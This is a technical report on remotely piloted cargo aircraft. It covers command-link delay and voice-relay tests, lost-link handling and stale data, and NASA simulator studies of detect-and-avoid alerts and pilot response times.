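The US company AURA Network Systems tested a link of this kind with relayed voice under an FAA contract that ran from September 2024 to September 2025, and reported the results in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems' Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay*. The stand-in for the remote pilot sat in the pilots' lounge at Mayville Airport in North Dakota, where equipment digitised the voice and sent it over the internet to a radio tower at Buxton. The tower transmitted it on AURA's own UHF frequencies, near 450 MHz, to a drone. A second radio on the drone passed the voice over an ordinary aviation VHF channel to a stand-in controller in a trailer on a farm. Replies followed the same path in reverse.

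The testers measured delay by sending recorded speech between the pilot station and the drone in flight. GPS kept the clocks at both ends synchronized.

| Direction | Recordings | Mean delay | Estimated 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot station to drone | 71 | 152 ms | 175 ms |
| Drone to pilot station | 68 | 170 ms | 193 ms |
| DO-377B limit | | 198 ms | 238 ms |

AURA estimated the 99th percentile of the delay, which only one transmission in 100 should exceed, by adding 2.326 standard deviations to the mean. This method assumes that the delays follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful because the raw data seem to form two clusters, one for each day. Delays from the drone to the station averaged about 166 ms on 10 June 2025 and 179 ms on 12 June. The longest delay was 199 ms, well below the limit of 238 ms, but about 70 recordings in each direction are too few to reveal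 a delay that occurs once in a thousand transmissions.

The testers also checked whether people could understand the relayed speech. Forty volunteers with private pilot certificates, most of them students, listened to recordings from each part of the path. In the rhyme test, they heard a word and picked it from six similar ones, such as "hold", "cold" and "told". In the message test, they filled in missing details, such as a heading or call sign, in typical air traffic control phrases. The FAA has used the same two tests to evaluate voice communications for uncrewed aircraft.

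| Path | Rhyme test, correct | Message test, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Controller to drone (VHF) | 72.9% | 91.5% |
| Drone to remote pilot (UHF) | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Controller to remote pilot (both legs) | 67.6% | 82.8% |
| Remote pilot to drone (UHF) | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| Drone to controller (VHF) | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Remote pilot to controller (both legs) | 81.7% | 91.7% |

Much of the loss from controller to remote pilot occurred on the ordinary VHF leg, before the speech reached AURA's link. Listeners got 27 per cent of the words wrong on that leg alone. If the two legs caused errors independently, listeners would get about 68 per cent of words right after both (0.729 × 0.939), close to the measured 67.6 per cent. In the other direction, the same calculation predicts 86 per cent, slightly above the measured 81.7 per cent.

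The message scores are harder to interpret. For speech sent from the remote pilot to the controller, listeners scored higher over both legs than over the first leg alone, although a relay cannot restore speech lost on the first leg. Differences of a few points in that column may therefore be chance. Listeners at the remote pilot's end still missed about one detail in six, and a wrong altitude or heading matters more than a wrong rhyming word. In normal operations the pilot reads instructions back, so the controller has a chance to catch mistakes.

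Volunteers then held live, scripted conversations. At the controller's end, 30 of 32 reported understanding everything. At the remote pilot's end, 18 of 33 did, and the other 15 understood most or nearly all of it. These ratings probably overstate how well people would understand each other during a flight. The drone's VHF radio had picked up interference in the air, so the testers kept the drone on the ground for every test that used VHF. In later trials in Maryland, AURA hung the antenna 20 feet below an identical drone, used a better-shielded radio and reported much less noise.

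AURA did not measure the delay on the VHF leg, so the total delay between controller and remote pilot remains unknown. The company tested only one small drone, which flew under the FAA's small-drone rules. DO-377B doesn't apply to such flights, but AURA used it as a benchmark because it expects larger aircraft to need voice relay. AURA also runs the network it tested. The FAA's *Broad Agency Announcement Program Final Reports* states that these reports give the contractors' opinions and not the agency's position.

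### Satellite and mobile networks

Satellite delay depends heavily on the height of the orbit. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down, and a reply takes just as long. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, where the same trip can take as little as 0.004 seconds. Processing and the ground network add to both delays.

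Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, compared Starlink with Verizon's 4G network from drones over rural areas of the United States. They measured both links at the same time and place. On Starlink, 95 per cent of round trips took less than 50 ms, while on 4G, 80 per cent took less than 150 ms. Measuring the links together gives better evidence than comparing separate studies, but the simultaneous measurements come from only two flight tests.

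At higher altitudes, the drone had a clearer path to the 4G masts and a stronger signal, but it was also in range of more masts and switched between them three to four times as often. Slightly more than half of these switches shortened the delay, while the worst lengthened it by 275 ms. The Civil Aviation Authority proposes that designers allow for such spikes in delay, and that drones using 4G or 5G generally stay below 400 feet, which is far below the cruising altitude of a cargo aeroplane.

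Starlink was sensitive to the direction of the antenna in these tests. Chintareddy and colleagues tilted the antenna on the ground to imitate a banking or pitching aircraft. Most positions gave round-trip times of 40 to 200 ms, but at a 60-degree tilt to the south the delay exceeded 800 ms and almost no data got through. Few cargo flights would bank so steeply, but an aircraft might in an upset, when the remote pilot most needs the data.

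Other measurements vary widely, even for the same kind of network. *Evaluating 5G Networks for U-Space Applications* (2024) reports that a 5G round trip in a dense city took 54 ms at ground level and nearly 60 ms higher up. *Accessing From The Sky* (2019) reports a worst-case 4G round trip of 127 ms for drones flying at 10 to 100 metres.

| Link | Conditions | Delay | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
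| AURA, UHF | Drone in flight | 152 ms up, 170 ms down (means) | One way, with voice |
| Chintareddy and colleagues, Starlink | Rural flights | 95% under 50 ms | Round trip |
| Chintareddy and colleagues, 4G | Rural flights | 80% under 150 ms | Round trip |
| *Evaluating 5G Networks for U-Space Applications*, public 5G | City, higher altitudes | Nearly 60 ms | Round trip |
| *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, private 5G | On the ground | About 30 ms | Round trip |
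| *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, low-orbit satellite | On the ground | 150–200 ms | Round trip |

AURA's delay of about 320 ms for both directions together looks long in this table partly because it includes the time to turn speech into data and back, which the network measurements leave out. A text alert on AURA's link might therefore arrive sooner than the voice did.

Honeywell's *Final Test Report* (2023) describes a setup closer to what an aircraft with several links, such as the Caravan, would need. For the FAA, the company fitted a drone with a satellite link through Inmarsat, a 4G link and a direct radio link, and ran 17 flights and two ground tests. It applied a limit from DO-377A, the previous edition of RTCA's standard, which requires a delay of no more than one second at least 95 per cent of the time. The 4G link met this limit in all 19 tests and the satellite link in 16. The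 direct radio link had faults during the first seven flights. After engineers fixed them, it met the limit but still dropped occasional messages.

Several links help only if the system can switch between them quickly. Honeywell commanded 65 switches and compared the time each took with limits of three seconds near the ground and five seconds in cruise. Fourteen switches, or 22 per cent, took too long. The company suggests that future systems accept messages over any working link, so that the aircraft and station no longer have to agree on which one is active.

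### Why delay affects steering first

A remote pilot who steers by hand makes continual corrections, and each depends on seeing the result of the last. Suppose a gust tips the wings by an angle *x*, and the pilot levels them at a rate proportional to the tilt on the screen. If the tilt on the screen and the pilot's correction together lag by *τ* seconds, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *τ*),

where *k* describes how strongly the pilot corrects. With no delay, the tilt shrinks smoothly to zero. With a delay, the pilot keeps correcting a tilt that has already gone and tips the wings the other way. In this simple model the overshoot begins when *kτ* exceeds about 0.37, and the swings grow larger each time when *kτ* exceeds about 1.57.

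For a pilot who corrects briskly, with *k* = 2 per second, overshoot begins at a delay of 0.18 seconds and the swings start to grow at 0.79 seconds. A Starlink round trip of 0.05 seconds leaves some margin for the pilot's reaction. With the satellite round trip of a second or more that Hobbs describes, the same pilot would lose control. The pilot could correct more gently, but the aircraft would take several seconds to recover from each gust, which is dangerous close to the ground. A better solution is to let the automation keep the wings level and have the pilot choose a heading or altitude.

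An alert doesn't involve this cycle of corrections, so the delay counts only once in each direction. In the first truck example, an extra half-second each way cuts the remote pilot's time to answer from 42.5 seconds to 41.5. If the camera finds the truck when the aircraft is only 20 seconds from the runway, the same delay cuts the time from 2.5 seconds to 1.5. The pilot's response time, which simulator experiments measure, must fit within the remaining time.

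### When the link breaks

Each end can detect a break by checking for regular messages from the other. If messages should arrive every 100 ms, one second of silence means ten in a row are missing. A link can also fail in only one direction. If the station's transmitter fails, the aircraft's data still reach the screen, so everything looks normal, but the aircraft receives no commands. The station can detect this if the aircraft includes in each message the number of the last message it received from the station.

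ICAO's standards, as reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, require automatic monitoring on the aircraft and in the station. The monitoring system must alert the remote pilot when transmission or reception stops, or when link quality falls below the required level. The pilot must also get an alert if the monitoring system fails.

A short break in the link counts as an "interruption", and becomes a lost link if it outlasts a set "decision time", which depends on the airspace and the operation. If the decision time is too short, the aircraft may abandon its route whenever it changes from one satellite or mast to another. A longer decision time lets the aircraft fly further without supervision, about 230 metres every five seconds at 90 knots. If Honeywell's drone had used the test limits as its decision time, each of the 14 slow changes could have triggered a lost link, unless data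 kept arriving over the old connection.

When the link breaks, the aircraft follows a preset plan that depends on the flight. In the Civil Aviation Authority's fictional examples, a crop-monitoring drone returns to its starting point, and a drone carrying medical supplies between hospitals 40 kilometres apart may return or circle. Returning is simple on a short flight but may be a poor choice near the end of a long one, when the aircraft has little fuel and its destination is close. The remote pilot and air traffic control need to know the plan in advance because they cannot change it during the break. If the pilot's radio calls also go through the aircraft, as in AURA's test, those calls stop too, and the pilot needs another way to reach the controller, such as a telephone.

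*Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* reports that a lost connection takes a few seconds to return on private 5G and a few minutes on the satellite link. An aircraft flying at 90 knots covers 4.5 nautical miles in three minutes. When the connection returns, ICAO's standards require the remote pilot to take an action before normal control resumes. This prevents an unstable link from repeatedly switching the aircraft between its preset plan and the pilot's commands. It also gives the pilot time to check where the aircraft is and what it is doing.

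Accidental or deliberate interference can break a link, and an attacker might try to send false data or commands. ICAO's standards therefore require the aircraft to be able to confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it. For links that pass through the internet, the Civil Aviation Authority proposes encryption and checking the identity of both ends. These measures make it harder to send false commands, but they don't stop jamming from breaking the link.

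### Old data on the screen

When the link is lost, the remote pilot still sees the station's own information, such as the clock, the map and the link status, but everything about the aircraft dates from the last message received. Unless old readings are labelled, they can be falsely reassuring. An altitude reading frozen at 2,000 feet suggests level flight, although the aircraft may be descending. A frozen picture of an empty runway looks much like live video, because an empty runway hardly changes.

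The station should therefore show the age of every item of data, not only of alerts, and change an item's appearance once it is too old to use. The age limit depends on the item. A ten-second-old fuel reading is still useful, but a ten-second-old position can be off by about 460 metres if the aircraft is flying at 90 knots. The station can estimate the current position from the preset plan, but it should mark this as a prediction because the aircraft may have had to depart from the plan. A controller with radar may be able to tell the remote pilot where the aircraft is.

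A working link can also deliver old data. Video may lag several seconds behind the altitude and speed shown beside it, and when a broken link recovers, stored messages may arrive in a burst. An alert about the truck could then appear after the truck has left, or a picture taken before the truck arrived could replace a newer one. ICAO's standards require time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time, which allow the station to order messages and calculate their age. As with the countdown in the truck alert, the station has to measure that age from when the camera or sensor took the reading.

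## Simulator experiments on traffic alerts

Researchers have tested alerts about other aircraft more thoroughly than any other automatic alert that reaches a remote pilot. In the 2010s NASA put professional pilots at a simulated remote pilot station, sent other aircraft towards theirs and measured the seconds between each alert and the pilot's command. The results helped RTCA write DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment. Response time also matters when an alert warns of a truck on a runway, though the experiments did not test that case.

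### Well clear as a number

US rules require pilots to see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, but give no distance. A remote pilot cannot judge this by looking out of the window, as a pilot in a cockpit does, so the alerting software needs a numerical definition. According to Rorie and Fern's *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, the FAA and a panel of researchers wanted the protected zone to be larger than the one in which a collision is close, but small enough that remotely piloted aircraft would not keep turning away from harmless traffic and disrupting controllers' plans.

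A fixed distance would not work well. Two miles is plenty between aircraft flying side by side and very little between aircraft flying at each other. The definition therefore includes a time, called modified tau:

*τ* = −(*r*² − *D*²)/(*r* × *ṙ*)

Here *r* is the range, the distance between the two aircraft, and *ṙ* is the range rate, which is negative when they are getting closer. *D* is a fixed distance called the distance modifier. When the aircraft are far apart, *D* has little effect, and modified tau is roughly the range divided by the closing speed, which is the time until they meet. As they get close, modified tau falls faster than this ratio and reaches zero when the range equals *D*, which helps detect slow approaches. If two aircraft are 0.8 nautical miles apart and closing at 10 knots, dividing range by closing speed gives nearly five minutes, but modified tau with *D* at 0.75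 nautical miles is only 35 seconds.

Shively and Fern give the 2016 draft thresholds for loss of well clear in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*. Two aircraft lose well clear when three conditions hold at once: modified tau is below 35 seconds, the aircraft are on course to pass within 0.75 nautical miles of each other horizontally, and their altitudes differ by less than 450 feet. The distance modifier is also 0.75 nautical miles. Three alerts come before loss of well clear.

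| Alert | Spoken words | When it sounds | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (caution) | "Traffic, monitor" | The other aircraft will pass close by, but outside the zone | Watch for a change of course |
| Corrective (caution) | "Traffic, avoid" | 55 seconds before loss of well clear | Agree on a maneuver with the controller, then make it |
| Warning | "Traffic, maneuver now" | 25 seconds before loss of well clear | Maneuver at once and tell the controller afterwards |

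### A head-on case

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 300 knots, or one-twelfth of a nautical mile per second. To find where they lose well clear, set modified tau to 35 seconds:

(*r*² − 0.75²)/(*r*/12) = 35, or *r*² − 2.917*r* − 0.5625 = 0

The positive solution is *r* = 3.1 nautical miles. The warning comes 25 seconds before the aircraft reach that separation, when they are 2.1 nautical miles farther apart. The corrective alert comes 55 seconds before they reach it, when they are 4.6 nautical miles farther apart.

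The last row of the table is for TCAS II, the collision avoidance equipment on airliners, which gives the pilot commands to climb or descend. TCAS II uses the same formula with smaller values, and the row is based on its settings for 5,000 to 10,000 feet.

| Event | Range | Time until the aircraft would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective alert | 7.7 nmi | 92 s |
| Warning | 5.2 nmi | 62 s |
| Loss of well clear | 3.1 nmi | 37 s |
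| TCAS II command to climb or descend | 2.2 nmi | 27 s |

The remote pilot therefore has 30 seconds to consult the controller before the warning sounds.

RTCA has since revised the thresholds. Wang, Wu and Monk, in *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning*, list the en route values for revision B of DO-365, which RTCA planned to publish in early 2021. For aircraft with a working transponder ("cooperative" aircraft), the thresholds are 4,000 feet (0.66 nautical miles), 35 seconds and 450 feet. The draft's 0.75 miles included a margin for sensor errors, so the lower figure changes the head-on case very little. For aircraft without a transponder, the thresholds are 2,200 feet, zero seconds and 450 feet. With no time threshold, the two aircraft in the example would not lose well clear until they were 0.36 miles apart, about four seconds before they met. Revision C has followed, and Reliable Robotics,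 in its report to the FAA on flight tests at Hollister, mentions another version in development.

### How long pilots take to respond

Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, ran two experiments with 21 pilots who had flown the Global Hawk or the Reaper, both large uncrewed aircraft. The pilots followed a mission route, answered chat messages and checked the aircraft's systems while other traffic crossed their path. In the first experiment, the median time from the alert to the pilot's first command was 16 seconds when the pilot acted without the controller's clearance and 27 seconds with it. In the second, which used better displays and training, the medians were 9 and 16 seconds. These figures exclude every encounter in which the pilot failed to remain well clear of the other aircraft, so they probably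 understate how long the slowest pilots take.

In the second experiment, pilots with more than 20 seconds of notice prevented 93 per cent of the predicted losses involving aircraft with transponders and 96 per cent of those involving aircraft without them. With 20 seconds or less, they prevented 50 and 76 per cent, respectively.

Shively and Fern's briefing covers what appear to be the same two experiments and adds a third. They conclude from the third that a pilot needs about 15 seconds to deal with a warning and about 25 seconds for a corrective alert, because talking to the controller adds about 10 seconds. These times run to the pilot's last command, because pilots often correct their first one. They also allow about 30 seconds for the aircraft to move out of the way.

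These numbers fit the head-on case almost exactly if the pilot starts at the corrective alert, which sounds 92 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The pilot finishes 25 seconds later and the aircraft takes 30 seconds to maneuver. That leaves 37 seconds before the meeting, which is when the aircraft would have lost well clear. A pilot who starts only at the warning, the last chance to stay well clear, finishes 47 seconds before the meeting. That leaves 10 seconds for a maneuver that may need 30, and a slow satellite link would use up one or two of those 10 seconds.

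### Whether a separate warning helps

The committee that wrote DO-365 disagreed about the red warning. Some members wanted to reserve it for imminent collisions and use only yellow cautions for well clear. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, argued for the warning by comparing two earlier NASA experiments. When 15 seconds or less remained, pilots waited for the controller's approval in 47 per cent of encounters without the warning and 20 per cent with it. But the displays also differed between the experiments, so the comparison could not isolate the warning's effect.

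NASA then tested the warning by itself. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues divided 15 pilots into three groups of five. Each pilot flew a simulated Reaper through four 45-minute scenarios, each with 15 encounters that would end in a loss of well clear if the pilot did nothing. The first alert came 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 seconds before the loss would occur. One group saw and heard only cautions. The second also heard "Traffic, maneuver now" when 25 seconds remained, but the symbol on the screen stayed yellow. The third heard the same words and saw the symbol turn red.

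With 35 seconds or more, the groups performed much alike. The table shows the encounters with 15 or 25 seconds of notice.

| | Cautions only | Warning sound | Warning sound and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to start entering a command | 5.95 s | 3.75 s | 3.05 s |
| Mean time to send the first command | 12.64 s | 8.90 s | 8.06 s |
| Tried to contact the controller first | 76% | 42% | 12% |
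| Lost well clear | 47.1% | 40.8% | 15.5% |

The second group responded almost as fast as the third but lost well clear nearly as often as the first, likely for two reasons. The first is that all three spoken alerts begin with the word "Traffic", and pilots said they could miss a change in the rest of the phrase while talking to the controller. A red symbol, by contrast, stays on the screen until they look. The second reason is specific to two pilots in the group, who each had one bad session in which they tried to avoid traffic by climbing. The simulated Reaper climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, so it needs 27 seconds to gain 450 feet, which is longer than the warning they had.

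*Warning Alert HITL Experiment Results* (Monk, Fern and Roberts, 2018), a set of slides from the same experiment, breaks down the losses by notice and includes those the researchers attributed to the equipment.

| Notice | Cautions only | Warning sound | Warning sound and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 75% | 63% | 36% |
| 25 s | 32% | 33% | 17% |
| 35 s | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 45 or 55 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

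The researchers held the pilots responsible for 53 per cent of these losses and the system for 47 per cent. The slides and the paper classify some losses differently, so their counts of pilot errors do not match. Most of the losses attributed to pilots happened because they called the controller when they should have turned. About half of those attributed to the system happened when the other aircraft sped up late, leaving less time to respond than the design allows.

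The rest came from bad advice by the display, which marked safe headings in green but calculated them as if the aircraft could turn instantly. A Reaper turns slowly, so some recommended turns made the conflict worse when a turn the other way would have avoided it. This fault caused 22 of the 43 losses at 25 seconds and 8 of the 11 at 35 seconds. The pilots did not suspect it, and one said afterwards, "I was safe… I already flew into the green bands".

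The slides also compare a traffic display built into the pilot's main map with one on a separate screen. Thirteen of the 15 pilots preferred the built-in display, and they rated it more accurate even though both showed the same data. But response times were nearly identical, and pilots lost well clear slightly more often with the built-in display (22 per cent) than with the separate one (18 per cent).

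The experiment provides good evidence for using the red symbol, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The statistical tests on response times treat about 300 encounters as independent observations, although they came from only 15 people. Three of the five pilots in the cautions-only group called the controller first in every encounter, however close the other aircraft was. Five pilots with different habits could have produced a noticeably smaller gap between the groups.

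### The preventive alert

The preventive alert, the lowest of the three, is a caution under DO-365B, but it requires no action and so meets the cockpit rule's definition of an advisory. The FAA's *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* (2021) reports a test of whether the difference matters. Thirty-two pilots of uncrewed aircraft flew a simulated firefighting mission to find and photograph hot spots. Some received the preventive alert as a caution and others as an advisory. A corrective alert or a warning sometimes followed.

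The alert level made no difference to how often pilots lost well clear or how quickly they maneuvered. Pilots who received the advisory were less likely to notice the traffic before a more serious alert arrived, but they still avoided it. The researchers describe the data as preliminary and want to know whether pilots find the caution a nuisance. If pilots can do without early notice of traffic that may never become a threat, an advisory seems the better choice, since it reserves cautions for things the pilot has to act on. The result might differ if the more serious alerts came later, because pilots would depend more on having seen the traffic early.

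### How far a small radar must see

A transponder makes an aircraft detectable from many miles away. To find aircraft without one, an uncrewed aircraft needs its own radar, and small aircraft can carry only small radars. *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons* (Monk, 2020) measured how far such a radar has to reach. Nine active-duty military pilots flew a simulated Shadow, a mid-sized uncrewed aircraft, with a radar range of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0 nautical miles. The study used the smaller well clear zone of 2,200 feet.

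In the fastest encounters, the other aircraft approached head-on at 170 knots and the Shadow flew at up to 100 knots, so they closed at up to 270 knots. The most notice each radar could give in these encounters is its range minus 0.36 miles, divided by 270 knots. The losses in the last column cover all encounters, including slower ones.

| Radar range | Most notice at 270 knots (calculated) | Lost well clear, all encounters |
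|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nmi | 15 s | 72% |
| 2.0 nmi | 22 s | 17% |
| 2.5 nmi | 29 s | 3% |
| 3.0 nmi | 35 s | 0% |

Pilots' reaction times hardly varied across the three shorter radar ranges, with the first command coming about seven seconds after a warning. With the 3-mile radar, every encounter began with a corrective alert. Outcomes differed because of the time that remained. Pilots lost well clear in 73 per cent of encounters when they had less than 25 seconds of notice, and in 2 per cent when they had 25 seconds or more. NASA recommended a minimum range of 2.5 miles and thought that pilots would probably need help from automation at shorter ranges. The recommendation does not account for link delays, errors in the radar data or the time a radar needs to confirm a detection, so a real installation would probably need a longer range.

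The shorter radar ranges also left pilots little or no time to consult the controller. With a 1.5-mile radar, every encounter began with a warning. At 2.0 and 2.5 miles, many corrective alerts lasted less than 15 seconds, often too short for the controller to reply. Pilots of larger aircraft can lose this time too. The first edition of DO-365 required a radar range of at least 6.7 miles, but in the head-on case above, the corrective alert is due at 7.7 miles. If the other aircraft had no transponder, a radar that just met the requirement would cut the time to consult the controller from 30 seconds to about 18.

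Monk's study also found a problem with late turns. Pilots turned 99 degrees on average to avoid the other aircraft, but the radar covered only 110 degrees to either side of the nose. After such a sharp turn, the other aircraft could leave the radar's coverage, and the pilot had to decide when to turn back without knowing where the other aircraft was.

### Collision-avoidance commands

If the aircraft lose well clear anyway, TCAS II or a similar system issues a command such as "Climb". Crews of ordinary aircraft must respond within five seconds. Rorie and Fern tested whether remote pilots could also respond that quickly. Six military pilots of uncrewed aircraft and four commercial pilots each faced 64 encounters, and in half of these the other aircraft swerved towards theirs at the last moment.

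Pilots obeyed 225 of the 235 commands (96 per cent) in these sudden encounters. When the command was the first alert they received, they responded in 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a well clear warning, partly because the command told them exactly what to do.

The average response took less than five seconds, with a published standard error of 0.17 seconds. If that error was calculated from the 59 separate responses, their standard deviation was about 1.3 seconds, and roughly one response in seven would have taken longer than five seconds. The measured times also exclude the delay on the control link, because timing stopped when the station sent the command.

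In nine of the ten refusals, the pilot knew about another aircraft without a transponder in the direction of the command. TCAS II detects only aircraft with transponders, so refusing was sensible. The pilots' general obedience is harder to interpret. Rorie and Fern cite data from live flights in which crews at similar altitudes followed fewer than half of such commands, probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged that it would miss. Remote pilots cannot see it, so they may obey more often in service too. But in the simulator, every aircraft that triggered a command would have come dangerously close, so no pilot had good reason to ignore a command on the grounds that the other aircraft would miss.

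### Pilots who expect traffic

Across these studies, pilots tended to respond faster as the task became simpler. The table gives the time from the alert to the first command. All figures are means except those for Santiago and Mueller. They grouped their results by whether the pilot had obtained a clearance rather than by type of alert.

| Experiment | Other tasks | Warning, or no clearance | Corrective alert, or with clearance |
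|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago and Mueller, first | Chat, system checks | 16 s (median) | 27 s (median) |
| Santiago and Mueller, second | Chat, system checks | 9 s (median) | 16 s (median) |
| Fern, third NASA experiment | Chat, system failures | 8–10 s | 18–27 s |
| Monk and colleagues, sound and symbol | Chat, radio changes | 8 s | 13 s |
| Monk, small radar | Chat, checklists | 7 s | 10–11 s |
| Rorie and Fern | None | 6 s | 9 s |

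Better displays explain part of the trend. Rorie and Fern attribute their pilots' short response times largely to the experiment, which removed distractions and primed the pilots to react with a steady series of encounters. Their pilots met 16 threats an hour, and those in the warning experiment met 20, or one every three minutes. In Monk's radar study, pilots still responded quickly when threats came only about every 11 minutes, but a pilot overseeing cargo flights could go a whole night without one.

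None of the experiments can show how long a remote pilot takes to respond when the first alert comes after weeks without one. The pilot may be away from the screen, or may spend the first few seconds working out what the sound is. A researcher or a retired controller played the air traffic controller, and in Rorie and Fern's study sat in the same room. On a busy frequency, a pilot may have to wait for a gap before speaking, so 10 seconds for the controller is probably optimistic.

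The scripts also left out most of the encounters pilots have in ordinary work. In the warning experiment, every scripted conflict was real, so the pilots never had to question whether the other aircraft existed and had little reason to hesitate. The results are best read as a lower limit on response times. If a well-trained pilot who expects traffic needs eight seconds to send a command, a design that allows five will fail in service. A design that allows 15 might work, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

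### Modelling the pilot

Estimating a rare risk such as a collision takes more encounters than any laboratory can put pilots through, so engineers simulate the encounters on a computer, with a few lines of code in place of the pilot. The results depend on the assumptions about the pilot built into that code.

Simulated pilots with the same average response time can fail at different rates. Suppose they have 12 seconds to act. A pilot who always takes 10 seconds succeeds every time, while one who takes 5 seconds in half of the encounters and 15 in the other half fails half the time.

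The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) studied how remote pilots' responses affect ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system that the US Navy planned to put on its Triton. ACAS Xu advises the pilot which headings and altitudes to avoid to stay well clear of traffic and, if that fails, commands a turn, climb or descent. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) models a remote pilot who perceives the traffic, interprets it, predicts what will happen and then acts. The researchers could vary how, how soon and how strongly the pilot responds to each kind of advice. They then simulated pairs of remotely piloted aircraft flying toward each other, both with ACAS Xu, first with fixed settings and then many times with random variation.

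The two methods could give very different results. Even limited sensor errors could change the outcome, because a slightly different position can lead to different advice and a different turn, which changes the situation for both aircraft. With some settings and geometries, the two aircraft swung back and forth and failed to get past each other. A simulation with one fixed pilot and perfect sensors can miss this. Another paper, Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, finds that validation studies have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent.

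Records of real pilots suggest it is risky to assume, as a common model does, that a pilot will make the smallest turn that avoids the conflict. Wang and colleagues report that pilots usually choose the direction that needs the smaller turn, but turn some degrees further than necessary. They also calculated the most efficient turns for a range of encounters. In most, the aircraft should turn towards the side the other aircraft is coming from and pass behind it. In 231 recorded encounters from NASA's simulations, only about three-quarters of the pilots' turns went that way.

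Simulations with real pilots support NLR's view that the return to the route is another weak point. In the third NASA experiment, 30 per cent of the losses that Fern attributes to pilots happened because they turned back too early. Stroeve and colleagues recommend extending detect-and-avoid systems to guide the pilot back to the route without starting a new conflict. NLR and Uppsala University have since asked remote pilots to compare ACAS Xu, which shows bands of headings to avoid, with a system that offers route guidance (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026, *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*).

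### Whether the aircraft should maneuver by itself

The simplest argument for automatic avoidance is that pilots sometimes have too little time to respond. Even with the best alert in the warning experiment, pilots lost well clear in 36 per cent of encounters when they had 15 seconds of notice. When Fern's test aircraft swerved about 10 seconds before the loss, pilots lost well clear 99 per cent of the time. A computer on the aircraft could start a turn almost at once, without sending anything over the link. When the link is lost, the pilot cannot respond, and Wang and colleagues say this case requires automatic avoidance.

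One objection is that the aircraft might maneuver unnecessarily. ASSURE (2021), a report sponsored by the FAA, examines how errors in ground and airborne sensors create false or misleading tracks, which show traffic that is absent or in the wrong place. An automatic system that responded to a false track could turn towards a real aircraft. The other objection, noted by Santiago and Mueller, is that a maneuver without clearance can cause a second conflict, because the controller has planned the traffic around the route each aircraft is supposed to fly.

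Both objections are strong when there is plenty of time. With 55 seconds, the pilot can ask the controller whether radar shows anything at that position and agree on a turn that suits the other traffic. If the aircraft turned by itself at that point, it would skip a useful check to save seconds it did not need.

The reasons for keeping a pilot involved are much weaker once the warning has sounded. The pilot is supposed to maneuver first and call afterwards, so the controller has no part in the decision whether a pilot or automation flies the maneuver. The pilot also can't do much to expose a false track, with no window to look through and no time to ask. When the warning experiment gave faulty turn advice, automation would have flown the wrong turns, but the pilots flew them too because they trusted the green bands. The best evidence for keeping a pilot involved at this stage is the nine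 TCAS II commands that pilots refused. That evidence supports better equipment at least as much, since a system that tracks aircraft without transponders, as ACAS Xu can, would not need a pilot to point them out.

An intermediate option is for the software to choose a maneuver and load it into the controls, so that the pilot only has to check it and send it. Two of the displays in NASA's second experiment did this. According to Fern, pilots using them spent two to three seconds entering the first command, compared with eight to nine on the other displays. They sent it 10 to 11 seconds after the alert, compared with 14 to 16. The time saved is worthwhile when 25 seconds are available, but would not be enough if there were only 10.

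A sensible division of responsibility would leave the corrective alert to the pilot and controller, and let the aircraft act by itself if the link is down or the pilot has not responded by the last moment a turn would still work. That moment depends on how fast the aircraft turns and climbs, so it would come earlier for a Reaper than for a Shadow. The aircraft should then report the maneuver to the pilot at once so that the pilot can tell the controller.

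### Flight tests

In April 2026, Reliable Robotics announced that it had completed detect-and-avoid tests for the FAA. The tests moved some of this work from the simulator into the air. Flying Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* (2026) reports that the company's Caravan flew more than 50 scripted encounters with a Cessna 182 around Hollister. The remote pilot was about 50 miles away. The automation flew the Caravan's approaches while the Cessna followed converging paths. The Cessna carried only the minimum equipment for broadcasting its position, as an older light aircraft might.

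Traffic alerts are difficult to get right near airports, because aircraft routinely fly closer together there than en route. A Cessna on a normal circuit of the airfield could easily come within 4,000 feet of a Caravan on approach, and thresholds meant for cruising flight would then trigger alerts about expected traffic. The company found that ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, behaved differently in en route and airport airspace, as it should.

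The project also involved radar on the ground. In one arrangement described in DO-365C, a ground station sends radar tracks up to the aircraft, where a computer determines whether to raise an alert. The alert would then be sent down to the remote pilot, so the information would cross a radio link twice. Reliable Robotics reported to the FAA that nobody had validated this arrangement, and called detect and avoid through all phases of flight a "critical gap" for commercial operations.

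The Hollister flights tested the equipment with real sensors and radio links, which no simulator can fully reproduce. They offer little evidence about how a remote pilot reacts to a surprise, because the remote pilot and the Cessna's pilot coordinated closely to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart. In NASA's earlier Flight Test 6, subject pilots used the detect-and-avoid system in live flights and gave their opinions of it.

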